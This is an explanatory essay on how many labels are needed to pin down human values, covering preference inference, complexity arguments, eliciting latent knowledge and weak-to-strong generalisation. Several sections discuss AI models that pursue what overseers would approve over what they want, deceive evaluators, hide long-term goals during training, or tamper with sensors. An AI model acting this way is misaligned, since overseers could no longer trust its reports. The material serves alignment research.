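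Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, reconcile these results with the cluster example, where the archive saved many labels. However narrow the gaps between clusters, a learner with enough labels can find the clusters from the labelled examples alone and doesn't need the unlabelled ones. But for a fixed number of labels, some problems have gaps so narrow that a learner using labels alone fails, while one that knows the clusters does well. Pretrained language models are closer to the second case, since their developers have far more text than labels. Even so, knowing the clusters helps a learner only if they match the distinctions the overseer cares about.

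### Did the preference cause the data?

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the likelihood of such a match depends on whether the learner is predicting an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect.

Suppose the items cause the verdicts. A mechanism that turns causes into effects usually works the same way whatever we feed into it. When it does, P(item) contains no information about P(verdict | item), so more unlabelled items should not improve the learner's estimate of it. Unlabelled data can help when the learner predicts a cause from its effect. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes marks that look like a 7, so a large pile of unlabelled handwritten digits will tend to form groups that match what the writers intended.

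This argument rests on a plausible assumption, and Schölkopf and colleagues say they prove no theorems. They tested the argument on published results. In one set of regression problems, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where the quantity to predict caused the inputs (p = 0.016). On nine datasets where the inputs caused that quantity, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, though before the analysis. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports the same pattern in language tasks.

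Knowing the archive can still halve the number of labels needed in the length example, so the claim that unlabelled data are pointless when predicting effects is slightly too strong. But the distinction between predicting effects and predicting causes is useful for thinking about preferences. When an overseer rates replies, each reply causes her verdict, so a million unrated replies from a random generator would contain no information about her standards. Her own writing is an effect of what she wants, so it can be informative even without ratings. If she once complained about untranslated Finnish quotations, she did so because she wanted translations.

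Other people's writing can also be evidence of what the overseer wants, because people with similar wants wrote it. Suppose the learner starts with no idea whether she wants the Finnish translated, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. It then reads enough text to conclude that 80% of readers like her want translations. That reduces its uncertainty to h(0.8) = 0.72 bits, so the text has supplied 0.28 bits. More text by the same readers can confirm the 80%, but only evidence about her can supply the remaining 0.72 bits by showing whether she is one of the other 20%.

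On questions where almost everyone agrees, text written by other people can provide nearly all the information about what one person wants. If 99.9% of people would not want a dangerous dose recommended, the uncertainty about any one of them is only about 0.01 bits. The text may also contain the distinction between wanted and unwanted answers, in which case a few labels could be enough to pick it out, much as one label can name a cluster.

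Written text is an incomplete record of human preferences, because people write about what they dispute or regret and seldom mention preferences that everyone already satisfies. Someone who asks for a book from the next room doesn't add that the furniture should not be damaged. These preferences may be easier to infer from how people arrange their surroundings.

### A room with an unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) treats a robot's surroundings as evidence about what the people who live there want. In the main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. But she has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't mind breaking it.

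An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it the more often she could have broken it. Suppose half of the convenient routes across the room would break the vase. If Alice didn't care, the vase would survive one crossing with probability 1/2 and ten crossings with probability about 1/1,000. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive all ten, so finding it intact afterward multiplies the odds that she cares by about 1,000. An intact carpet isn't evidence either way, because it would look the same whether or not she minded walking on it.

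The algorithm of Shah and colleagues, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this reasoning into a calculation:

1. It describes each state of the room by features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. The unknown weights are θ.
2. For any given θ, it predicts how she would act, assuming that she errs more often when her options are close in value.
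3. It considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the state the robot finds, s₀, and adds up their probabilities: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ).
4. It adjusts θ to make s₀ as probable as possible, while a prior keeps the weights from becoming too large.
5. It adds the inferred reward to the reward that Alice specified, and the robot plans its actions to maximise the total.

The researchers compared this method with following only the specified reward and with two penalties for side effects. One applies to any change in the room's features. The other, relative reachability, applies to actions that make some states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

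| Situation | Specified reward only | Penalise change | Relative reachability | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Breaks the train | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Harvests them |
| Train needs a battery, which the instruction omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Supplies it |
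| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The robot that penalises change breaks the train because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple example, the robot using the inference method inferred from just two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples harvested. A penalty on side effects could not have led it to harvest apples, because the penalty contains no information about what she wants done.

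The method fails for the far-away vase. Alice's route never took her near it, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the robot had no evidence that she did. Surprisingly, the robot did better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then had to consider that she might have started at the purple door, from which her shortest route would have broken the vase.

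The battery example is also ambiguous. Alice had put one of two batteries into the train, and the algorithm inferred both that she wanted a running train and that she disliked having batteries, because the two preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well. This did no harm in the experiment, but in another house, a robot with this reward might throw away the spare batteries. As with potential shaping, a reward that works in one environment can be wrong in another.

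Results also depend on how long the robot assumes Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, since one or two actions could have served many goals. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it may underestimate how much she wants something done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she probably doesn't care much about apples.

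All of these tests used tiny simulated worlds in which the robot had an exact model of how everything worked and the researchers chose the features by hand. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic but necessary when the robot observes only a single state. A robot can't infer which parts of a room Alice is responsible for without information about whether vases break on their own or apples fall into baskets. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how rooms and people work, so they may need fewer such assumptions, but Shah and colleagues did not test this.

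The second step of the algorithm also assumes that Alice is usually competent. Without this assumption, the algorithm would again have the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a pile of dirty dishes could mean that she likes dirty dishes or that she is too busy to wash them.

Some preferences don't show in people's behaviour. Shah and colleagues point out that their method would miss people's preference for an atmosphere that contains oxygen, because human actions don't explain why the oxygen is there. They think this limitation matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems, which could change things that people have never had to protect.

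### Whose preferences, and which ones?

Rooms and texts are usually shaped by many people. If two flatmates disagree about the heating and only one can reach the thermostat, the temperature reflects what that one wants. Text similarly overrepresents people who write a lot. If a tenth of the population writes most of what appears about a subject, the most common view in the text may be one that most people reject. A learner can correct for this if each text's author is known, but the correction requires a choice about how much weight each person should get.

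Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people with different goals. Preferences they share, such as keeping vases intact, would then be distinguishable from each person's own task. This should work well for shared wishes. When people's wishes conflict, for example over the heating, the model could describe the disagreement precisely without revealing whom the robot should obey.

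The reward a robot infers from the state of the room can also conflict with an instruction. It usually favours leaving things as they are, because the room already reflects what Alice wanted, whereas she usually gives an instruction because she wants a change. If she asks the robot to clear out a cupboard, the full cupboard is evidence that she wanted those things, and the instruction is evidence that she no longer does. Shah and colleagues traded the two off with a single number, λ, which they tuned for each method they compared. They suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants.

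Even for one person, "what she wants" can mean several things. An overseer may say that she wants full reports but open only the summaries. Her stated preference is for reports, and her revealed preference, the one her behaviour suggests, is for summaries. Her considered preference, the one she would reach after thinking about it for an afternoon, might be for summaries with the figures checked. Enough data about her could let a model predict all three, but it would not determine which of them is U, because that is a choice about what the system is for.

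How much unlabelled data reveals about a person's preferences depends on which kind of preference we mean. Emails contain plenty of evidence about stated preferences, and reading logs contain plenty about revealed ones. Considered preferences are harder to learn, because if a person never thinks a question through, there is no record of what she would have concluded. A learner can only extrapolate from people who did think about similar questions, and must assume that she would reason as they did.

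If she tries to settle the matter by telling the system to go by what she does and ignore what she says, the system can obey only by giving priority to something she said.

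## How few labels could select a concept the model already has?

Pretraining text includes extensive discussion of every kind of preference that might count as U. Novels, court judgments and advice columns often discuss the differences between what people say, what they do and what they would want on reflection. A model trained on them may well acquire a concept of what people want. If so, the labels only have to select that concept from those the model already has.

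*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) makes a detailed case of this kind, and a reviewer of the post compares it to pointing. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at one power socket and then another, you conclude that she means power sockets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from. Both ideas fit what she did, but two examples are enough because you already think in terms of power sockets.

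### An address in the model

The relevant quantity is K(objective | world model), the complexity of an objective given a world model, which is everything a trained network represents about how the world works. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the objective. Here the program can use the world model without adding to its own length. A program that checks a summary's figures from scratch would have to define summaries, figures and correctness. If it can use a language model's concepts, it may need little more than a way to identify the right one.

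In the ideal case, the model has a million candidate concepts, all equally likely, and one of them is exactly what the overseer wants. Selecting it takes log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 20. An overseer who is right 75% of the time supplies at most 0.19 bits per comparison, so she needs about 106 comparisons. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 1 bit.

| Candidate concepts | Bits needed | Comparisons, never errs | Comparisons, right 90% of the time | Comparisons, right 75% of the time |
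|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 53 |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 | 38 | 106 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 30 | 57 | 159 |

These are minimums, but the number of comparisons actually required need not be much higher. Suppose each wrong concept disagrees with the right one on a random half of the comparisons. A standard bound from coding theory then shows that 266 comparisons by the least accurate overseer in the table are enough to pick the right concept out of a million with 99% probability.

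Similar concepts take more labels to separate. "Summaries with correct figures" and "summaries with correct figures outside the footnotes" might differ on only one comparison in a hundred. Even an overseer who never errs would have to label 459 random comparisons for a 99% chance of seeing one where the two concepts differ. If she suspected a problem with footnotes, she could tell the concepts apart with one well-chosen comparison.

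### Could real training need so little data?

Hilton (2022), in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, gives reasons to expect that a few labels will be enough and reasons to expect that many will be needed. The number affects how developers should work. They could scrutinise each of a few hundred labels and perhaps consult the public about it, but they would have to delegate the work for millions, which means training labellers, checking their work and watching for sabotage.

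Large models learn new tasks from fewer examples than small ones do, especially after pretraining. Hilton suggests that developers could teach a model everything about the evaluation process from unlabelled data, then use very few labels to make the result of that process its objective. For a model that understands exactly what we mean, the instruction "be intent aligned" (try to do what your overseer wants) contains very little information.

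By contrast, reinforcement learning from scratch takes tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master simple video games. Scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data, have a separate term for each, so making a network larger can't compensate for missing data indefinitely. These laws describe networks trained from scratch, but Hilton expects pretrained networks to need some minimum amount of data too. A model that has learned all about the evaluation process may also be better at exploiting it.

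The table suggests that the minimum could be tiny. Hilton raises a bigger problem for the optimistic argument, which is that models will do harder and more specialised work, so it may take more information to specify how we want them to behave. A commenter mentions that Google employs thousands of people to rate search results and gives them a 200-page handbook on what makes a result good. At 500 words a page and about 1 bit per token, the handbook contains over 100,000 bits, even though its readers already know what "good" means. Some of it must be repetition or common sense, but a 20-bit address could replace it only if the model already had Google's particular idea of a good result.

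In the comments, one researcher proposes aiming for a few hundred hours of human feedback. Hilton replies that recent systems had used thousands of hours, and that developers would probably be willing to spend over 1% of their total training costs on alignment. That budget would pay for far more labels than the ideal case requires.

### Do predictive models have a concept of human values?

The pointing argument requires that a short description can locate human values within the model. Good predictions don't guarantee this. Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but finding those values among the molecules would be no easier than finding them in the people. K(values | world model) can therefore be very high even when the world model is excellent.

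A molecular simulation of a forest also has no variable for "tree". Yet networks trained only for prediction often represent trees by the activity of one neuron, or by one direction in the combined activity of several. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference a mile away. A network with limited capacity has to make predictions without tracking all that detail, so many different networks end up with the same summary.

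Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent human values this simply. If they do, he gives a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback will make a system adopt that representation as its goal. He puts the chance of the whole path at about 10% in the short term and half that in the long term. These are personal estimates, and he offers no calculation to support them.

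He later stressed the distinction between the things people care about and their values, which he thought nearly all his readers had missed. He is fairly confident that the things, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values are, because values vary far more between cultures than the idea of a tree does.

The reviewer with the power sockets thinks "human values" covers at least two concepts. One is what an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection, which the reviewer admits he would not recognise after seeing ten examples. The other is whatever people mean by the phrase. A language model surely has this second concept, but the concept is full of contradictions, and the reviewer would not want to live with a system that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the words. So the concept that is easiest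 to select may not be the one the overseer needs.

Another reviewer restates Wentworth's argument without referring to neural networks. If the rule behind the labels has a short description in terms of whatever produces the unlabelled data, a learner can use the plentiful unlabelled data to learn the rule from fewer labels. The reviewer adds that the learner will always need some labels and some assumption about how they relate to values. A better world model won't correct that assumption if it is wrong.

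### How complex are human values?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that alignment is very hard, wrote an early essay about a man who wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building. The man also wants her alive and unhurt, and he has many other conditions he would never think to state. Since a brain is finite, some finite description covers every judgement he would make. But Yudkowsky writes that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small."

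The human genome gives an upper bound on the information in the inborn part of human values. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each one of four letters and so at most 2 bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. In a talk on alignment, Wentworth argues that the true figure is far lower because most genes build the body and have little to do with values. He estimates that the rest is no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a crude face detector.

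Wentworth calls this remainder the generators of human values. The generators are simple, but they produce complex values from a lifetime of experience. A system with the right generators and similar experience could, in principle, develop values within the ordinary range of human variation.

Even simple generators would take many labels to specify from scratch. If there were 100 of them at 10,000 bits each, a learner would need a million bits, or about 5.3 million comparisons at 0.19 bits each. The pointing argument instead relies on K(values | world model), the length of the shortest description of the values given the world model. This can be 20 bits even if describing the values from scratch takes billions of bits.

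Commenters on the talk doubt that one can discard so much of the genome. A thyroid disorder can change a person's mood, and so the values she expresses, even though the genes that build the thyroid look like "mere biology". People might also want different things if adolescence lasted two days. Others point out that a child who grew up without any culture would have very different values from ours, and the genome doesn't contain culture.

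Another objection is that a genome, though a short description, would take an unrealistic amount of computing to turn into a set of values. A learner would have to simulate the growth of a body and brain and then the experiences of a life. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but no computer can work out most of those moves exactly. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a learner can only test a candidate against labels if it can compute what that candidate predicts. Pretraining avoids this problem if it has already produced the concept in a form the model can use.

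### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

OpenAI's GPT-4 showed evidence of such a concept in 2023. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that GPT-4 usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Developers could ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

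Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. His argument about complexity concerned what the system pursues. He thinks it is much harder to put something into a system's preferences than into its predictions.

A participant in the debate reduced Barnett's case to a very short program that asks GPT what is good. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger would know little about the decision and would think too slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the system that decides. That is a good reply to the critic, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that a fast and well-informed answer about what is good is useful only if the system acts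 on it.

In a similar argument, a commenter disputed Wentworth's description of the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values. The commenter said that such bits are everywhere, since a camera pointed at almost anything collects some, but that nobody knows how to use them to make a system aim at a particular result. Wentworth replied that a bit, by definition, halves the number of possibilities, so data that nobody can use for that purpose are not information about values. The commenter compared this to having a fast connection to someone who speaks another language, where the problem is translation rather than capacity. Wentworth then said that the hard part was getting bits that are actually about human values.

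They were partly talking about different unknowns: U, which is what the overseer wants, and the concept in the model that steers its behaviour. A model can encode U fully and still be steered by something else. The ideal case of 20 bits assumes that each label both identifies the right concept and causes training to make that concept steer the model.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, accepted that better world models make human values easier to point to, but denied that this helps by itself. They make every other objective easier to point to as well, and training tends to find the simplest objective that fits the data. If the intended objective takes 40 bits to specify given the world model and a rival takes 30, a simplicity prior favours the rival by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If a better world model shortens them to 20 and 10 bits, the odds stay the same, because they depend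 only on the difference between the two lengths.

The number of competing goals matters too. Hubinger worries about models with some unrelated long-term goal that behave well in training because it helps them achieve that goal later. A great many such goals would fit the data. If there were a million of them at 30 bits each, and the intended objective took 20 bits, together they would still be about 1,000 times as probable as the intended objective. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how many bits such goals take in a real network. Another participant questioned how anyone could tell from current evidence whether a language model merely predicts good behaviour or has it as a goal. Hubinger thinks the success of language models suggests that a pure prediction objective may be fairly simple, but he is unsure whether it is simpler than a deceptive one.

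### What she wants and what she would approve

The rival concept "what the overseer would approve" is especially hard to rule out, because it describes where the labels come from. Suppose the overseer wants summaries with correct figures, and she approves summaries whose figures look correct to her. A pretrained model may have both concepts. Wherever she judges correctly, they predict the same label, so those labels carry zero bits about which concept is the target, however many she gives. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem for honesty. If a trainer makes no mistakes, training rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for telling her what she believes.

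Labels on which she errs carry information about the target, but they favour the wrong concept. Suppose the worse summary looks better to her in one comparison out of a hundred, and she also slips at random 10% of the time. In those comparisons, the probability that she chooses the better-looking summary is 90% under "approve" and 10% under "want". Each time she chooses it, the evidence shifts towards "approve" by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Allowing for her random slips, the average shift in these comparisons is about 2.5 bits.

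Hilton points out that such errors reward a model for deceiving its evaluators and become more common as the model's work becomes harder to judge. Adding more labels of the same kind makes the problem worse.

Wentworth proposes stopping training before the model can distinguish human values from the process people use to produce the labels. The labels must be good enough to select human values over unrelated concepts, but too few or too noisy to reveal that process. The model would then use real human values as an approximation to its flawed feedback. Wentworth admits that there may be no point at which the labels meet both conditions.

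In the example, the window exists only if "approve" is a more complex concept than "want". Suppose that, given the world model, "approve" takes 30 more bits to describe because it has to include the overseer's blind spots. About 12 comparisons in which the worse summary looks better to her would cancel that advantage for "want", and she would reach that number after about 1,200 labels. Selecting "want" from a million unrelated concepts takes at least 38 labels from someone who is right 90% of the time, so the window would run from a few dozen labels to about 1,200. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons would be far past it and would contain nearly 1,300 bits of evidence for "approve".

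A model may also have many versions of the concept "approve". A commenter argues that a language model will have separate concepts for what various groups of people say about values. Labels based on what people say will probably fit one of these concepts better than they fit the values themselves, and this becomes more likely as the number of such concepts grows. The commenter therefore expects Wentworth's path to fail even if he is right about natural abstractions.

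### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the same problem for plain facts. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each possible plan, a predictor forecasts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but the video looks just as good for others that let a thief replace it with a fake or that tamper with the camera.

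To predict that video, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. In their example, both the predictor and the human use Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities.

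The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might record what is at each position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator finds the diamond's position and reports which description applies.

The human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted video, and outputs what a person would conclude from them. When someone tampers with the camera well enough to fool people, it outputs that the diamond is safe.

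If the people who label the training cases make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training. If the labellers do make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

The example is deliberately simple, and the report acknowledges that real networks are much messier than Bayes nets. Its method is to propose a training strategy, look for any plausible case in which the strategy would fail, and reject the strategy if there is one. Such a case shows that a strategy can fail, but not how often.

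### Better labels for the reporter

One way to separate the reporters is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the cases. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9. An observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now answers wrongly, while the direct translator answers correctly.

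But a better human simulator, one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses, would get it right too. It would match the operator's labels in training and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if the assistants are honest, training may discover things faster than anyone can explain them. A future network that predicts how proteins fold might need far less compute than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With a realistic amount of compute, the vault's predictor could use facts that the best-informed human doesn't know, and the simulator could imitate that human.

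Christiano's "learning the prior", later called imitative generalization, tries to give people whatever the predictor has learned. The computer searches for changes to people's picture of the world, such as a new fact about transistors, and selects them by how well they help people predict the data and how plausible people find them. People then use the improved picture to label new cases. This is meant to make generalisation depend on human judgement about what is plausible rather than on the network's inductive bias.

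The main objection is that the most predictive picture might consist entirely of variables people don't recognise, with none for "diamond" or "thief". People could use it to predict the video but not to say where the diamond is, so they would again need a translator. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might recognise the right translation once they saw it, because everything would make sense, but they want a checking procedure that works on any such picture.

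### Which reporter is simpler?

If no labels separate the reporters, the choice between them depends on inductive bias. The translator might be simpler, because it needs only a rule for each concept, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. However, as the predictor grows, the translation may get longer while the human model stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator takes fewer bits. A predictor that works with molecules needs a longer translation than one that works with solid objects, and a predictor that works with quantum fields may need an even longer one.

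Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might make training prefer the translator, and find a possible way round each one.

| Training penalises | Why this might count against the simulator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It contains a whole model of human reasoning | The translation could be longer than that model |
| Computing time | It has to reason like a person about each case, while the translator reuses the predictor's work | The human reasoning needed in training may be easy |
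| Use of late steps in the prediction | It needs the finished video | What people will believe may be clear before what will happen |
| Reporters that work with many predictors | It reads only the plan and the video, so it works with almost any predictor | It can recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with the rest |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | It judges each case separately | It can learn to look consistent to people |

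For example, a thief might rig the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. A reporter would need less time to predict that people will believe the diamond is safe than to predict whether the thief takes it. If training rewards early answers, the reporter may learn to stop after the first prediction and answer "safe".

Christiano and colleagues are most hopeful about computing time, because they can't rule out that the translator is reliably faster on some set of training questions. They also think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

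For a language model, the simulator may be simpler than the complexity row suggests. Pretraining text consists largely of what people say, so the language model already has a detailed model of human answers, which a reporter could use instead of learning its own. Christiano's earlier work on "inaccessible information" raises a similar worry. Information is accessible if we can check it directly, or if a model trained on things we can check would also report it correctly. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, but what she is thinking may not be. Christiano calls the bad outcome the instrumental policy. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* quotes his definition, which amounts to giving whatever output will score best on the checks.

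*Introduction to inaccessible information* (2021) argues that the instrumental policy probably has a shorter description than the honest one, because an honest model also needs a way to translate what it knows into words. The truth can also sound less convincing than a false explanation. Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today because he refuses it every third day. "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds more convincing, so a person who can't check may reward it.

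Failure in this setting has consequences beyond a few wrong answers. If people can recognise plans that make money or paperclips but can't recognise plans that are good for humanity, systems with the cruder goals will have an advantage. Christiano thinks we would have to find a way to extract the missing information or stop people from using the information they can extract.

Hubinger's analysis of training for honest answers also depends on relative complexity. He looks for a prior under which answering honestly is simpler, given the world model, than predicting human answers. Both are short compared with the world model, which contains nearly all the complexity, so a small difference between them could determine which one training produces. The weakness of any such argument is that the difference depends on how the network represents things, a problem shared by Armstrong and Mindermann's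 "reasonable" languages.

### After the 2021 report

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes an approach that uses pairs of cases in which the camera shows exactly the same thing but the diamond is safe in only one. The human simulator must give the same answer in both cases, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. A dishonest reporter might pass this test by basing its answers on a hidden detail unrelated to the diamond.

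Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a different approach, presented as informal work in progress. The aim is still to tell a safe diamond from one that only appears safe, but without translating all of the predictor's latent knowledge. In ordinary cases, the predictor predicts that a diamond will be visible because there is one in the room. If it makes that prediction for some other reason, the system can raise an alarm, even if nobody understands the reason.

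This requires defining the "reason" for a network's output in a way that a computer can apply. It also requires a way to avoid false alarms, since a new and good lock would be an unusual reason for the diamond to stay in place. If people have to decide which unusual reasons are harmless, they will again be labelling cases they may not understand.

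## Can a model learn more than its weaker overseer knows?

A human simulator copies its overseer's mistakes, but a model can also be right more often than the person whose labels it learned from. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation when the trained model (the student) is more capable than the labeller (the teacher).

A model can learn more than its weaker overseer knows without violating the data processing inequality, because the pretraining text can contain information that the labels lack, and independent mistakes in the labels tend to cancel.

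Suppose an overseer sees 25 summaries with the same kind of mistake and spots it each time with probability 0.75. If her slips are independent, the majority of her labels will be right 99.7% of the time. Now suppose she always spots three kinds of mistake and never spots a fourth. If the four kinds are equally common, she is still right 75% of the time overall, but her labels on 25 summaries with the fourth kind are all wrong. A learner that assumes independent slips will give odds of 3²⁵ to 1, or about 850 billion to 1, in favour of her wrong answer, and each further label triples those odds. Developers can't infer from her overall accuracy which case they are in.

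### A small model in place of the overseer

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of a person. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and used it to label new examples. Then they trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct labels, and they call its performance the strong ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing as pretraining the smallest.

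Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its teacher and 1 for a student that does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. In a side experiment with images, AlexNet, an old classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. A newer network was right 64.2% of the time when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% of the time when trained on correct labels. The PGR is therefore 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. The newer network was pretrained on images without labels, so it can't have been repeating answers from its pretraining data.

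The main experiments covered three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
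| Reward modelling (predict which reply people prefer) | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | More pretraining on the replies, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The confidence loss mixes the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions, which are rounded to yes or no. If the teacher gives an answer a 10% chance of being correct and the student predicts that it is correct, the largest student trains towards 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775 instead of 0.1. A confident student can therefore keep disagreeing with the teacher. The rounding also relies on the developers knowing that about half the answers should be "yes", a small piece of information that the teacher's labels need not contain.

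The preference task had the worst results of the three, and it is the closest to what developers need. Random errors in the test labels are not enough to explain this. If they reversed a quarter of the labels, all three accuracies in the formula would move halfway towards 50%, and the ratio would stay the same. Burns and colleagues leave the difference between the tasks open. The extra pretraining did help, and it used both replies in each pair without revealing which one people had preferred, so it added to X, not Y. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text may have given the student help that a weak overseer could not provide.

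In follow-up experiments, the research group EleutherAI tried several ways to improve the student. Only one, a variant of the confidence loss, showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

### When the student copies the mistakes

In ordinary training, the student scores best by reproducing every label its teacher gives, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data this should lead to perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. In their experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

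To see what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added the teacher's answer to the end of each question. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. They also made imitation hard by reversing labels at random until the labels were as accurate as a weak teacher's. The student couldn't predict these mistakes and became much more accurate than its labels.

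In the main experiments, the larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than the smaller ones. That is encouraging, but a human overseer's mistakes may be much easier for a model to predict, because language models pretrain on a large body of text by people, while GPT-4 had not pretrained on a large body of text by GPT-2. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the two main reasons their experiments may be too optimistic. The other is that the pretraining text probably contained answers to many of their test questions, or to similar ones.

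### Gain as disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. They measure errors and disagreement by the average squared difference between two sets of scores:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

Suppose the overseer's true scores for four summaries depend only on length, and the student can learn only scores that depend on length. The teacher's scores are noisier.

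| | Short summary 1 | Short summary 2 | Long summary 1 | Long summary 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Student | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The student has to give both short summaries the same score, so it fits the teacher best by using the average of the teacher's two scores, which is 7. For the same reason, it gives both long summaries a 3. Its disagreement with the teacher is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, which is exactly how much lower its error is than the teacher's.

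The proof treats each set of scores as a point in space. Training picks the point closest to the teacher out of all the points the student can reach. The true scores are also within reach, and the reachable points are assumed to form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two reachable points is also reachable. The student can therefore reach every point on the straight line between its own scores and the true ones. None of these points is closer to the teacher than the student already is, so the angle at the student between the direction of the teacher and the direction of the truth must be at least 90°. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

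The student gains because it can't represent all of the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher had scored both short summaries 6 and both long ones 2, the student would have copied the scores exactly and gained nothing. For the same reason, this student may not imitate its teacher perfectly even with unlimited data, whereas a student that can represent anything its teacher does would.

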